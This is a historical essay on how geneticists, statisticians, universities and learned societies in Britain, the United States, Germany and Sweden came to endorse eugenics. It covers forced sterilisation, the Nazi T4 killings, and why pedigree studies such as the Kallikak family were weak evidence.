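# How scientific communities came to endorse eugenics, and why their safeguards failed

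## What was eugenics, and what did it do?

Eugenics was a programme to improve human heredity by influencing who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word in 1883 from the Greek for "good in birth". The movement spread from Britain to the United States, continental Europe, Latin America and Asia. Levine and Bashford (2010) date its peak to the 1920s in their introduction to an Oxford handbook on the subject. Scientists criticised it heavily in the 1930s, and political criticism after the Second World War damaged it more. By then many governments had adopted eugenic policies. Doctors working under eugenic laws sterilised several hundred thousand people, many by force, and the German state went on to murder disabled patients.

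Physicians, statisticians and geneticists led the eugenics movement, and many of its backers were eminent. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) counts the inventor Alexander Graham Bell and the Nobel laureates Charles Richet, Alexis Carrel and Hermann Muller among its supporters. The movement also drew heavily on progressive and reform politics. *Eugenics*, a timeline of the movement by the US National Human Genome Research Institute, now calls the theory pseudoscientific. Much of what eugenicists claimed deserves that label, but it can mislead readers about who made the claims. Czech and colleagues consider it a misconception that Nazi medicine was mostly pseudoscience, because German researchers belonged to respected international networks that also promoted eugenics.

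### Galton's idea

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton traced eminence through the relatives of distinguished men and concluded that ability passes from parent to child much as physical traits do. His first pedigrees were of his own family, the Wedgwoods, Darwins and Galtons. Livestock breeders had long improved their animals by choosing which ones to mate, and Galton thought people could improve themselves in a comparable way, by means "more merciful and not less effective" than natural selection.

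In *Eugenics* (1904), a lecture to the Sociological Society in London, Galton defined the field as the science of all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race. He used "race" loosely, often for the stock of a single population, though the lecture also uses the word for racial groups, which it ranks. He wanted the "useful classes" to have more than their share of children. He dealt only briefly with what would count as an improvement. He thought moral character was too contested to settle, so he left it out as far as he could and listed qualities that he thought everyone but "cranks" would want: health, energy, ability, manliness and a courteous disposition.

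In the lecture, Galton asked for research into heredity, a register of thriving families and enough social disapproval to prevent unsuitable marriages. He did not propose compulsion, and he warned that hasty action would discredit the science. He also hoped that eugenics would enter the national conscience "like a new religion".

Eugenicists came to distinguish positive eugenics, which encouraged births among people judged fit, from negative eugenics, which sought to prevent births among people judged unfit. Stern (2021) gives marriage counselling and contests for "better babies" and "fitter families" as American examples of positive eugenics. At the family contests, which began at a Kansas state fair, doctors examined whole households and graded their "eugenical worth". Negative eugenics included bans on marriage, confinement in institutions that kept the sexes apart, and sterilisation.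 Most national movements pursued both kinds at once. By 1908 Galton was describing limiting the birth rate of the unfit as the first object of eugenics, ahead of encouraging births among the fit.

Much of the urgency came from a fear about birth rates. Galton told his 1904 audience that high civilisation seemed to lower fertility in the upper classes. Karl Pearson, the statistician who became the first Galton professor of eugenics at University College London, discussed the declining fertility of the able in a 1909 lecture. Cain's *Pearson 1909 The Scope and Importance to the State of the Science* treats that lecture as the founding statement of Pearson's concerns. NHGRI's *Eugenics and Scientific Racism* explains that American eugenicists used "race suicide" to mean that immigrants and "non-Nordic races" were having more children than native-born whites of northern European descent.

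If two groups start at equal size, and couples average four surviving children in one and two in the other, the first group will be twice as large as the second after one generation and eight times as large after three. This changes the population's heredity only if the groups differ in heredity to begin with, children closely resemble their parents, and few people move or marry between the groups. A gap in birth rates between rich and poor does not show that any of these conditions holds.

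### Genes, carriers and two rival schools

Whether the fear had a basis depended on how heredity works, and in 1900 biologists were only beginning to find out.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences one or more traits. Genes come in different versions, or variants, and a person has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A dominant trait shows in anyone with even one copy of the variant that causes it. Huntington's disease is dominant, and a parent with one copy of the variant passes it on to half of his or her children on average. A recessive trait shows only in people who inherit the same variant from both parents. Someone with one copy is a carrier, who does not show the trait but can pass on the variant. A child of two carriers has a one-in-four chance of showing the trait, a one-in-two chance of being a carrier, and a one-in-four chance of inheriting no copy.

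Most copies of a rare recessive variant are carried by people who look unaffected. Suppose that one in every hundred copies of a gene is the recessive variant, and that people choose partners without regard to it. The chance of inheriting two copies is then 1/100 × 1/100, or one person in 10,000. The chance of being a carrier is 2 × 1/100 × 99/100, or about one person in fifty. People who show the trait carry only a hundredth of the variant's copies, so preventing all of them from having children would barely change how common the variant is in the next generation.

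Gregor Mendel worked out the basic patterns of inheritance in pea plants in the 1860s, but biologists took little notice until 1900, when several of them reached the same results. The Mendelians, led in Britain by William Bateson, the biologist who gave genetics its name, looked for discrete inherited factors. The biometricians around Pearson doubted that such factors explained much. They measured traits that vary by degree, such as height, in large numbers of relatives, and calculated how strongly parents and children resembled one another. Tall fathers tend to have fairly tall sons, but the sons do not fall into a neat ratio of tall to short. The two schools quarrelled bitterly for years. In 1918 R. A. Fisher, a British statistician, geneticist and committed eugenicist, showed that both could be right, because many Mendelian factors, each with a small effect, add up to the smooth variation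 that the biometricians were measuring.

Both sides of the quarrel between biometricians and Mendelians included eugenicists. Pearson, a biometrician, was one, and so was Charles Davenport, an American biologist and Mendelian who founded the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910. The Office's fieldworkers compiled pedigrees, or family trees marked with traits, and its staff used them to infer how traits such as "criminality" and alcoholism were inherited. But families share homes, diets and schooling as well as genes, so neither a pedigree nor a correlation shows by itself which of these is responsible for a trait. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Office under Davenport, drafted the model sterilisation law that Virginia followed and Nazi Germany partly copied.

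### Who was "feebleminded"?

Feeblemindedness was the trait that most concerned American eugenicists. Reginald Punnett, a leading British geneticist, told the first International Eugenics Congress in 1912 that the evidence on it pointed to "a case of simple Mendelian inheritance". But doctors and officials used the word loosely for people they judged to be of low intelligence or bad conduct, and it did not refer to any single condition. *Racialization and Reproduction* reports that it was the most common diagnosis in California's institutions, where it described people who seemed unable to do productive work or conform to normal behaviour. Staff typically started from mental test scores and sorted patients into grades such as "moron" and "imbecile".

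Victims of abuse could receive the same diagnosis. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage girl who told a local religious leader in 1928 that a family member had repeatedly raped her. He did not believe her. The Utah State Hospital admitted her, diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilised her. After her release, the religious leader conceded that another relative had probably been selling her for sex.

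The people eugenicists worried about varied from place to place. In Britain they were mainly the urban poor, and in the United States they were mainly poor rural whites, southern European immigrants and African Americans. Levine and Bashford argue that much, if not most, eugenic intervention fell on marginal members of the majority population rather than on racial outsiders, though race was never absent. The German sterilisation law of 1933 listed schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness, "congenital feeblemindedness" and several other conditions. Feeblemindedness alone accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of all the forced sterilisations. Czech and colleagues write that the category was vague enough to let doctors and judges fall back on social and economic criteria. They applied it to many Sinti and Roma, and to people officials called "asocial".

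### How many people were sterilised?

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and 31 other states had followed by 1937. Stern puts the number of people sterilised under these laws at about 60,000, and Czech and colleagues at 64,000 or more. The Lancet commission estimates that Germany sterilised at least 310,000 people, and possibly more than 350,000, which is fewer than the 400,000 that NHGRI and many older accounts report. By one estimate, about 5,000 Germans died from the procedure, nine in ten of them women.

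The figures for Sweden and Japan need more care. *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* notes that from 1935 to 1975 Swedish law allowed sterilisation on medical advice without the patient's consent. Historians usually put the Swedish total at about 63,000, but that counts every operation under the sterilisation laws, including many that patients asked for. In Japan, government figures in JURIST's *Japan top court finds forced sterilisation law unconstitutional* (2024) show about 25,000 operations under the Eugenic Protection Law of 1948, 16,500 of them without consent. ABC News' *Japan's top court orders government to compensate disabled people* reports that all 25,000 were done without consent. Consent is also an unreliable measure, because institutions in Alberta and British Columbia made sterilisation a condition of release.

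| Country | Years | People sterilised | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907–1970s | 60,000 to 64,000 or more | Operations under state eugenic laws (Stern; Czech and colleagues) |
| Germany | 1934–1945 | 310,000 to 350,000 or more | Forced sterilisation under the Nazi regime (Czech and colleagues) |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | about 63,000 | All operations under the sterilisation laws, both requested and forced |
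| Japan | 1948–1996 | about 25,000 | Operations under the 1948 law, 16,500 of them without consent (JURIST) |

### From sterilisation to killing in Germany

In 1920 the German lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche called for the legal killing of people with severe mental illnesses and disabilities, whose lives they described as "unworthy of living". Doctors and lawyers were divided over the idea, but the Nazi state put it into practice. In August 1939 the interior ministry ordered doctors and midwives to report young children with serious disabilities, and staff on special hospital wards then killed many of these children, mostly with overdoses of sedatives. That autumn Hitler signed a secret authorisation for the killing of adult patients. Planners at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, the address that gave Aktion T4 its name, sent questionnaires to asylums, and physicians used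 the completed forms to decide who would die.

The programme's own records count 70,273 people gassed at six centres by August 1941, according to *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*, an article from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). Hitler then stopped the gassings after protests by clergy and families, but hospital staff kept killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war. Czech and colleagues count at least 230,000 victims in all, and USHMM counts 250,000. Men who had worked for T4 became prominent among the German staff of the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, and the planners of the Holocaust adopted the gas chambers designed for T4.

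How directly the sterilisation programme led to the killing of patients is still in dispute. Some people were victims of both. Wilhelm Werner, an asylum patient in Bavaria with a diagnosis of "idiocy", was forcibly sterilised in the 1930s, made more than forty drawings about it, and died at the Pirna-Sonnenstein killing centre in 1940. But sterilisation mainly targeted people living outside institutions who might have children, while the killings targeted long-term patients who probably never would. The T4 doctors seem to have cared more about whether a patient could work than about whether the illness was hereditary.

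Eugenics and the Nazi killings shared a practice of grading people by their value to the nation and an argument about what it cost to keep them. Public health offices under the Nazis had already been recording people in these terms. In Vienna, a city of about two million, the heredity register held information on 767,000 people. Officials there defined a person's worth mainly in economic terms and inferred biological quality from it. Eugenics had accustomed a great many doctors to ranking lives before the war gave the regime a pretext and a cover for killing, though it would be too strong to say that eugenics by itself produced the killings.

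### Facts, aim and policy

An expert who endorsed eugenics could be endorsing factual claims about heredity, the aim of improving a population, or coercive policy to achieve it.

Eugenicists made factual claims, including that intelligence runs in families for genetic reasons, that feeblemindedness is a recessive trait, and that the unfit were outbreeding everyone else. Evidence could settle each claim separately, and a person could accept them all without being committed to any action. Levine and Bashford distinguish Darwin, who described people and nature as they were, from Galton, who wrote about how they should be. Bateson tried to keep to description, as Darwin had. When he declined Davenport's invitation to the 1921 eugenics congress, he wrote that the real question was whether to keep genetics and eugenics apart.

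To improve humanity, eugenicists had to judge which human qualities were better, and Galton's list of agreeable traits was meant to make that judgement look easy. People could share this aim without supporting force. In his 1904 lecture, Galton relied on knowledge and custom, and eugenicists in Russia opposed sterilisation in principle.

Defenders of coercive policy also have to believe that officials can identify the right people, that preventing their births will have the predicted effect, and that the benefit justifies overriding a person's refusal. Geneticists can help judge whether the policy would work, but they have no special authority on whether a state may operate on someone who refuses. Members of the same eugenics society could disagree about all of this, so a famous person's membership doesn't show which of these claims they believed.

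## How did scientific institutions come to endorse it?

Scientists' support for eugenics grew by small steps over about twenty-five years. A biologist might give a lecture, join a committee, accept a grant or add a closing chapter to a textbook. Each step could bring benefits such as a salary, a laboratory or recognition for a new science. The eugenics societies gained scientific standing in return.

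### Britain

Campaigners founded the Eugenics Education Society in London in 1907. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "first and foremost a propaganda outfit", which gave lectures, published and lobbied the government. By the outbreak of the First World War it had more than 1,000 members, including many doctors, politicians, lawyers, teachers and clergy, and a significant number of women. Its leaders also wanted the support of experts on heredity, but the two main groups, the biometricians and the Mendelians, were in dispute with each other. In 1910 the society's president, the barrister Montague Crackanthorpe, told both groups in his presidential address that eugenics needed them both.

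Galton, the biometricians' patron, had paid for eugenic research at the University of London since 1904. When he died in 1911, he left the university money for a chair of eugenics, and Pearson, who held the chair, built a department of statistics around it. In his thesis *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that eugenics greatly helped to establish statistics as a field. Because of the endowment, the chair kept its name for decades. Fisher took it over in 1933, followed in 1945 by Lionel Penrose, who had spent much of his career attacking eugenic science.

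Among Mendelians, eugenics entered the textbooks almost at once. Punnett, Bateson's junior colleague at Cambridge, wrote *Mendelism* (1905), which has been called the first genetics textbook. He ended it with an appeal to readers who suspected that hygiene and schooling were only palliatives. "Education is to man what manure is to the pea," he wrote, meaning that it helps the individual but does nothing for the offspring. Bateson closed his own *Mendel's Principles of Heredity* (1909) with three pages on "Sociological Applications", predicting that some communities would soon apply genetics to their own populations. These passages required little of their writers and gave general readers a reason to care about crosses between varieties of pea.

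In the summer of 1912 the society held the First International Eugenics Congress in London. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, welcomed the delegates and told them they had a duty to convince the public that the study of eugenics was among the most pressing needs of the day. Punnett gave his talk on feeblemindedness the next afternoon. That year he joined the society and became the first holder of a new Cambridge chair of genetics named after Balfour. Balfour accepted honorary membership in the society a year later.

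Balfour and Punnett then led the geneticists' own organisation, the Genetical Society, which Bateson and the botanist Edith Rebecca Saunders founded in 1919. Balfour was its first president, until 1930, and Punnett was its second. A young British geneticist in the 1920s would have seen that the field's most senior patron and the holder of its best-known chair both belonged to the eugenics society. Bateson, who never joined, was the main exception. Aylward and colleagues don't suggest that Punnett owed his chair to eugenics.

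Of the scientists the Eugenics Education Society supported, R. A. Fisher proved the most valuable to it. As a Cambridge undergraduate he helped found the university's eugenics society, and in 1911 he told its members that he had devoted himself almost entirely to biometrics and Mendelism because they were the two lines of research most important to eugenics. After graduating he took a dull job with an investment company in London and spent much of his spare time at the Eugenics Education Society's offices, where he became close to its president, Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles Darwin.

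When war came, poor eyesight kept Fisher out of the army and he left London to teach in a school. Darwin did not want to lose him, so despite a tight budget he arranged to pay Fisher's weekly train fare into London and £100 a year for "about one quarter of your working time". Fisher was to spend that time on the society's business or, if there was none, on eugenic research.

The arrangement gave Fisher an office, a good library and a connection to London science at a time when he had no research post. He taught himself much of his genetics from the society's books and reviewed dozens of new books for its journal, *The Eugenics Review*. During this period he also wrote several early papers, including the 1918 paper that reconciled biometry with Mendelian genetics. After the Rothamsted agricultural station hired him as a statistician in 1919, he kept writing the reviews without pay because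 he thought most eugenicists knew too little genetics.

By the mid-1920s Fisher was an authority in both statistics and genetics, and the society used his reputation. It distributed thousands of copies of an article in which he calculated the effects of sterilisation. He was a convinced eugenicist before anyone paid him, but the stipend allowed him to become a leading scientist, and the society could then present him as an independent expert.

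In February 1927, a year after Bateson's death, the society (by then called the Eugenics Society) tried to recruit the rest of the profession. Leonard Darwin had begun drafting a bill to legalise the sterilisation of people judged mentally unfit, and he wanted recognised geneticists to vouch for it. Every member of the Genetical Society received a circular inviting them to join. Fisher signed it with four others who already belonged to both societies: the embryologist Ernest MacBride, the physician C. J. Bond, and the biologists Julian Huxley and Alexander Carr-Saunders. They wrote that politicians and doctors would never fully appreciate heredity unless biologists who had studied it lent their support.

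A month later the Eugenics Society's council elected four new members from the Genetical Society, including Saunders, the Genetical Society's surviving founder. Four was a small number from a whole learned society, which suggests that many British geneticists were content to stay out. But the Eugenics Society could still claim several of the most eminent.

### The United States

American geneticists joined earlier and in larger numbers. In 1906 the American Breeders' Association, which brought together biologists and practical breeders of plants and animals, set up a Committee on Eugenics. Ludmerer, in *Genetics and American Society* (1972), notes that many people date the American movement from this committee. David Starr Jordan, the president of Stanford University, chaired it. The committee's purpose was to investigate human heredity and to emphasise "the value of superior blood and the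 menace to society of inferior blood", so it had one of its main conclusions before it had done any research. *Kallmann Syndrome* mistakenly attributes this purpose to the whole association.

Charles Davenport gained more from eugenics than perhaps any other American scientist. In 1904 he was an associate professor at the University of Chicago who wanted a station for experiments on evolution. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research body endowed by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, built one at Cold Spring Harbor and made him its director. Time's *Science* recounts that the station began with plants and animals, and that Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, established the Eugenics Record Office next door a few years later. Davenport had persuaded her to fund the Office, and the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller gave smaller sums. The Carnegie Institution took over the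 Office in 1918 and funded it until 1939, when it withdrew after critical reviews.

From then on, one of the world's leading genetics laboratories and the country's main centre of eugenic advocacy shared a site, a director and a funder. A visitor or a congressman could easily have mistaken one's work for the other's. The Office also employed fieldworkers, many of them women with biology degrees who had few other ways into paid scientific work. Eminent outsiders sat on its committees, including Alexander Graham Bell on deafness and the psychologists Robert Yerkes and Edward Thorndike on mental traits.

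The London congress of 1912 appointed an American committee to plan a second congress for 1915, but the war delayed it until September 1921. It met for a week at the American Museum of Natural History in New York, with Bell as honorary president. DeSalle (2021), in *The Eugenics Movement in Retrospect*, describes enthusiastic press coverage and an exhibition on eugenics at the museum. Henry Fairfield Osborn, a palaeontologist and the museum's president, gave the welcoming address, which the journal *Science* printed in full.

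The programme mixed ordinary genetics with politics. One of its four sections was on "Human and Comparative Heredity" and another on "Eugenics and the State". One volume of the published proceedings contains both a paper by Herbert Jennings of Johns Hopkins University on inheritance in single-celled organisms and one by Leonard Darwin on the aims of eugenic societies. Jennings could present his work without endorsing eugenics, but his presence made the meeting look more like a scientific congress.

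The 1921 congress also appointed a committee that set up what became the American Eugenics Society, according to Eugenics Watch's *American Eugenics Society*, a membership list compiled by opponents of the movement. The society's first president was the Yale economist Irving Fisher (no relation to R. A. Fisher), who called eugenics "incomparably the greatest concern of the human race". Later presidents in the 1920s and 1930s included two zoologists, a sociologist, a geographer and C. C. Little, a mouse geneticist who was then also president of the University of Michigan.

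Universities made eugenics part of students' ordinary education, which a campaigning society could not do. Harvard was the most prominent of these universities. Charles Eliot, who had retired as its president in 1909 after forty years, was still one of the best-known educators in the country when he wrote in 1911 that Indiana's sterilisation law had "blazed the trail which all free states must follow". He became a vice-president of the London congress in 1912 and helped to organise a national conference on "race betterment" in Michigan in 1914. His successor, A. Lawrence Lowell, gave the Eugenics Record Office access to Harvard's records so that it could compare alumni with their sons. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's eugenics era* (2016) finds that for many years hardly anyone of note at the university objected.

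Harvard professors also spread eugenics to students elsewhere through their textbooks. William Castle, a professor of zoology, taught a course called "Genetics and Eugenics" and wrote a widely used textbook with the same title, which Harvard University Press published with the university's seal on the title page. In it he argued that the state should sterilise people with inherited feeblemindedness or keep them in institutions. Yerkes included a chapter on eugenics in his introductory psychology textbook of 1911. In one of the most popular economics textbooks of the time, Frank Taussig recommended preventing people of "poor physical and mental endowment" from reproducing. A student could encounter eugenics in zoology, psychology and economics, and reasonably conclude that the three fields had reached it independently. Davenport's *Heredity in Relation to Eugenics* (1911) became the standard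 text for college eugenics courses, and more than a third of the period's high-school biology textbooks cited it.

In *The Eugenics Page*, the anthropologist Marks claims that every genetics textbook of the era argued for eugenics. That is probably too strong, but his main example is telling. The first edition of *Principles of Genetics*, by Edmund Sinnott and Leslie Dunn, has a chapter that casually discusses whose stock ought to be eliminated. Editions published after the crash of 1929 omit the chapter, and Dunn later became an outspoken critic of racist biology.

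### How many geneticists joined?

Ludmerer wrote that every member of the first editorial board of *Genetics*, the American journal founded in 1916, took part in the eugenics movement or gave it support "at some point during the movement's early history", and he named five of them. *Current Literature*, a botanical journal's column of notices, listed all ten members when the first issue appeared. Ludmerer's claim is often repeated less cautiously, as saying that every member supported eugenics.

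| Board member | Evidence of support for eugenics |
|---|---|
| C. B. Davenport | Founded and directed the Eugenics Record Office |
| W. E. Castle | Taught eugenics at Harvard and wrote a leading textbook on it (Harvard Magazine) |
| E. M. East | Argued for eugenics in several popular books (Harvard Magazine; Ludmerer) |
| E. G. Conklin | Wrote in 1915 that the study of heredity might in time produce better people (Ludmerer) |
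| Raymond Pearl | Promoted eugenics in print from 1908, then attacked the movement in 1927 (Ludmerer; Marks) |
| H. S. Jennings | Sat on the American Eugenics Society's advisory board in the 1920s, then resigned (Marks) |
| T. H. Morgan | Lent his name to the Eugenics Record Office as a director but did very little for it (Ludmerer) |
| B. M. Davis, R. A. Emerson, G. H. Shull | Ludmerer offers none |

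The evidence is good for five of the ten and thinner for Jennings and Morgan. Ludmerer gives neither an example nor a footnote for Davis, Emerson and Shull. Shull had worked at Davenport's experimental station, but on plants, which isn't evidence of his views on people. The claim may still be true, but the evidence supports only that at least seven of the ten had some connection with the movement, and one of those connections was nominal.

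Broader counts support this. Ludmerer estimates that "perhaps as many as half" of American geneticists took part in the movement at some time. He found that 42 of the 100 American geneticists on the general committee of an international genetics congress in 1928 had done so. In 1929 the American Eugenics Society's advisory board had nineteen geneticists, and only nine of them held the star that *American Men of Science* gave to people whose colleagues had voted them eminent. These figures and Ludmerer's are hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that virtually every geneticist of note sat on the board.

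Geneticists were also a small minority within the movement, making up about a tenth of the more than one hundred people who served on that board in the 1920s. Of 143 leading eugenicists who contributed to a circular called *What I Think About Eugenics*, only eight had any training in genetics or biology. One popular author boasted of avoiding even books on heredity. So a large share of geneticists endorsed a movement led mostly by people who could not understand their work.

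### Germany and Sweden

In Germany, the state and the country's most prestigious research organisation, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, backed eugenics before the Nazis came to power. In 1927 the society opened an Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics in Berlin, under the anthropologist Eugen Fischer. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, helped to pay for a national survey of the German population that Fischer led. It also helped to fund a new building for a psychiatric institute in Munich, where Ernst Rüdin ran a department that studied mental illness in families. The building grant does not show that the foundation endorsed eugenic policy, because the Munich institute also did a good deal of laboratory and clinical research. But the grant did help Rüdin's department, and he later became one of the main scientific advocates of the 1933 sterilisation law.

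The benefits grew under the Nazis. *Geschichtsbewusstsein und historische Verantwortung in der deutschen Humangenetik* (Krischel, Fangerau and Söhner, 2021), a study of how German geneticists have dealt with this past, gives Hans Nachtsheim as an example. He headed a department at the Berlin institute from 1941 to 1945 and worked mainly on rabbits. He never joined the Nazi party, and the historian Alexander von Schwerin concludes that he rejected racism but knowingly benefited from the priority the regime gave to biology. In 1943 Nachtsheim took part in low-pressure experiments on children with epilepsy from the asylum at Brandenburg-Görden.

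In 1919 the Mendelian Society in Lund, Sweden, used eugenics to help raise money for a new journal. *A century of Hereditas* reports that the society's appeal emphasised the benefits of genetics for plant breeding and eugenics, and that its members approached seed companies, mill associations and breweries. According to *Race biology*, the society told patrons that the social uses of the science would soon be of the utmost importance, and that controlling antisocial behaviour mattered more than any financial return. The society had the money by the end of the year, and then added Herman Lundborg, a leading Swedish eugenicist, to the editorial committee. The geneticists evidently thought that mentioning eugenics would help, but it may not have been what persuaded the seed merchants and brewers, who probably cared more about plant breeding.

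### Why did experts join?

Historians have offered several explanations. MacKenzie's is about class. Eugenicists ranked people mainly by mental ability, which the professional middle class had in place of the aristocracy's land or the industrialists' capital. A theory that put heritable talent at the top of society therefore flattered doctors, lecturers and civil servants. *Hereditary Genius*, Edwards's review of MacKenzie's book on British statistics, describes the movement's leaders as coming from a class that could "disguise self-interest behind proposals for social reform". Some of the British eugenics society's policies fit this explanation well. It campaigned for income tax rebates for parents, so that children would cost the professional classes less. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane complained in 1924 that many of its members also opposed measures to help poor children at the expense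 of the rich.

Class explains the ideas of eugenics better than it explains which scientists joined the movement. Nearly all American geneticists of the period were Protestants from old American families, as Ludmerer notes, but perhaps half of them did not join, so their shared background can't explain why the others did.

Thomas Leonard, a historian of economics, emphasises the politics of the Progressive Era in *Illiberal Reformers* (2016). American Progressives wanted trained experts to run a more active state, and many of them put the good of society above the rights of individuals. They reasoned that if experts could regulate railways and purify milk, they could also manage heredity. The Wisconsin sociologist Edward Ross exposed corruption, defended academic freedom and was a leader of the American Association of University Professors, but he also supported compulsory sterilisation.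 The popular writer Albert Wiggam wanted technologists "in control of every field of human need and desire". Leonard's account explains why Americans so readily turned a theory of heredity into laws, and why reformers who distrusted politicians did not also distrust eugenicists. Doctors had a similar faith in expertise. *Expertise and the “new science” of eugenics*, a study of medical journals from 1907 to 1927, traces how the profession went from seeing eugenics as a fringe cause to regarding it as a medical emergency and a moral duty.

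Support came from conservatives and socialists as well as Progressives. Balfour was a Conservative politician, and Fisher held conservative views. "Eugenics and the Left" (1984), by the political scientist Diane Paul, showed that many socialists were in favour too. Haldane, who later became a Communist, was a founding council member of Oxford's eugenics society in 1913. As Aylward and colleagues summarise Paul's argument, he and other critics on the left objected to a eugenics that served the existing social order, but took the value of a "socially responsible" one for granted. They held that nobody could tell good heredity from bad until rich and poor lived in similar conditions. This breadth probably made joining easier, because a scientist could support eugenics without seeming to take a political side. The people best placed to object to its class bias also often shared its aim.

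Ludmerer thinks genetics itself was the immediate cause. Mendel's laws let breeders predict the results of a cross, and before about 1910 many geneticists believed that each trait depended on a single gene. The work of the German biologist August Weismann had also persuaded them that better schooling or nutrition would not improve the next generation's heredity. Together these ideas made selective breeding seem both possible and the only approach that would work. As evidence, Ludmerer points to fifteen early geneticists with official memoirs from the US National Academy of Sciences. Nine wrote about eugenics for a general audience. All nine had been publishing research before 1900, but none had written on any social topic until after that date.

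The timing fits, but it would also fit other explanations. In the years after 1900, Progressive reform was at its height, and these men became senior enough for editors to want their opinions. Ludmerer also found no single teacher or institution behind the pattern. Two of Morgan's best-known students, Hermann Muller and Alfred Sturtevant, became interested in applying genetics to people, but a third, Calvin Bridges, did not. In Britain, Aylward and colleagues find that training did affect which kind of eugenics people favoured. Cambridge taught that genes fix traits, while Oxford taught that every trait depends on both heredity and environment. Both universities had a student eugenics society.

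Eugenic hopes also drew some scientists into genetics. Muller told Davenport in 1918 that he had never cared about genetics "purely as an abstraction" and had always been drawn by what it might do for people. Fisher had said much the same as a student. If people enter a field because they hope to improve humanity, many of its experts will favour a programme that promises to do so before they have examined the evidence, and their later agreement is weaker evidence that the programme is sound.

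The best-documented explanation is that a young science needed money and standing, as Fisher's stipend, Davenport's two institutes and the Swedish appeal show. This explains the behaviour of institutions better than that of individuals. Castle and East already had posts at Harvard when they argued for eugenics, and Morgan, who did the most important genetics of the period at Columbia, barely took part. Harvard could afford to refuse money. In 1927 it turned down $60,000 from the estate of J. Ewing Mears, a Philadelphia surgeon who had wanted it to teach eugenics, in particular the surgical treatment of "the defective and criminal classes". The university was reluctant to let a donor commit it to a position on sterilisation, but it continued to support eugenics.

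## Was the scientific case sound by the standards of its day?

Scientists made the case for eugenics by using family trees to argue that feeblemindedness and similar traits were hereditary, and arithmetic to estimate how quickly those traits would become rarer if the people who had them stopped having children. The arithmetic was mostly right, but the family trees were poor evidence, and many did not meet standards that leading eugenicists had themselves published.

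### How field workers built pedigrees

A pedigree can be good evidence of inheritance. If about half the children of every affected parent in a family have an extra finger, over several generations, a dominant variant is by far the most likely explanation. The trait is also easy for any doctor to identify. When T. H. Morgan published *Evolution and Genetics* in 1925, the medical literature contained hundreds of pedigrees of physical and other defects, and Morgan accepted that many malformations were hereditary.

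American eugenicists used the same method to study intelligence and conduct. A field worker usually began with one inmate of an institution, visited the relatives, and asked neighbours about those who had died or moved away. She wrote a short description of each person. Staff then turned the descriptions into letters on a chart, such as F for feebleminded, N for normal and A for alcoholic.

Much of the information was hearsay. For example, Anna Wendt Finlayson, a field worker for the Eugenics Record Office, published a study of the Dack family of western Pennsylvania in 1916 (Allen 2011, *Eugenics and Modern Biology*). She described William Dack, who had died almost fifty years earlier, as a "peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank, stole sheep and did not seem very intelligent, relying on the memories of a few of the oldest settlers. She did meet James Dack, and judged from his conversation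 that he had a "child-like mind". The Office inferred patterns of Mendelian inheritance from descriptions like these.

### The Kallikak family

The best-known pedigree came from the Vineland Training School in New Jersey, which housed about 400 people classed as feebleminded. The psychologist Henry Goddard directed research there, and field workers investigated every inmate's family. Goddard described one of these families in *The Kallikak Family* (1912), giving it a pseudonym made from the Greek words for "good" and "bad".

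The field workers traced the ancestors of a young woman at the school, whom Goddard called Deborah, back to Martin Kallikak, a soldier in the American War of Independence. As Goddard told it, Kallikak had a son by a feebleminded girl he met in a tavern, and later married a woman from a respectable family. Goddard counted 480 descendants of the son, and classed 143 as feebleminded, 46 as normal and the rest as undetermined. He counted 496 descendants of the marriage, and found no feeblemindedness among them. Both branches had the same male ancestor, so he attributed the difference to what the girl in the tavern had passed on.

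But the two women's descendants inherited circumstances as well as genes, since one branch began with an unmarried mother and the other with a prosperous household. Goddard also had no verdict on 291 of the 480 people in the "bad" branch. Nobody at Vineland knew the unmarried mother's name, and Barker (1989) remarks in *The Biology of Stupidity* that her feeblemindedness is the only thing anyone seems to know about her.

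Barker also points out that the story does not fit Goddard's own genetics. If feeblemindedness is recessive and the son showed it, Martin Kallikak must have been a carrier. Each of his seven legitimate children had an even chance of inheriting his copy, so the chance that none did is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. On Goddard's theory, the respectable branch almost certainly carried the same variant, so there was no contrast between good and bad blood.

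*Who Shall Be Born* (1913), an article from Vineland, shows how staff there diagnosed people in retrospect. It describes a pretty young woman who had worked as a servant far from home and whose daughter was at the school. The writer concedes that nobody at the time had considered her feebleminded. The article presents her as a striking instance of the public's failure to recognise defectives, though a more cautious investigator might have wondered whether the people who knew her were right.

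Many readers were impressed. *Feeble-Mindedness; Its Cause and Consequences* (Duggan, 1915), a review of Goddard's next book in a medical journal, called the book apparently "the most thorough and important work" ever done in the field. Official opinion in Britain had turned by 1934, when a government committee on sterilisation dismissed Goddard's research as unscientific. The committee thought his instructions to his field workers were so slanted that they naturally "succeeded in finding what they were told to seek". According to Aylward and colleagues, later researchers also found embellishment and fabrication in the work, but readers could have seen the flaws in the method without knowing about the fabrication.

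### What was wrong with the method

To work out how a trait is inherited, a geneticist has to be able to tell who has it, and the label "feebleminded" was too loose for that. If some of the people marked F on a chart had suffered a birth injury, others had a rare genetic disease and others had never been to school, the proportion of Fs among their relatives is not evidence about any single gene. T. H. Morgan made this objection in 1925. He thought it "extravagant" to claim a single Mendelian factor for feeblemindedness until someone could say where the condition began and ended, and how many physical defects might produce it.

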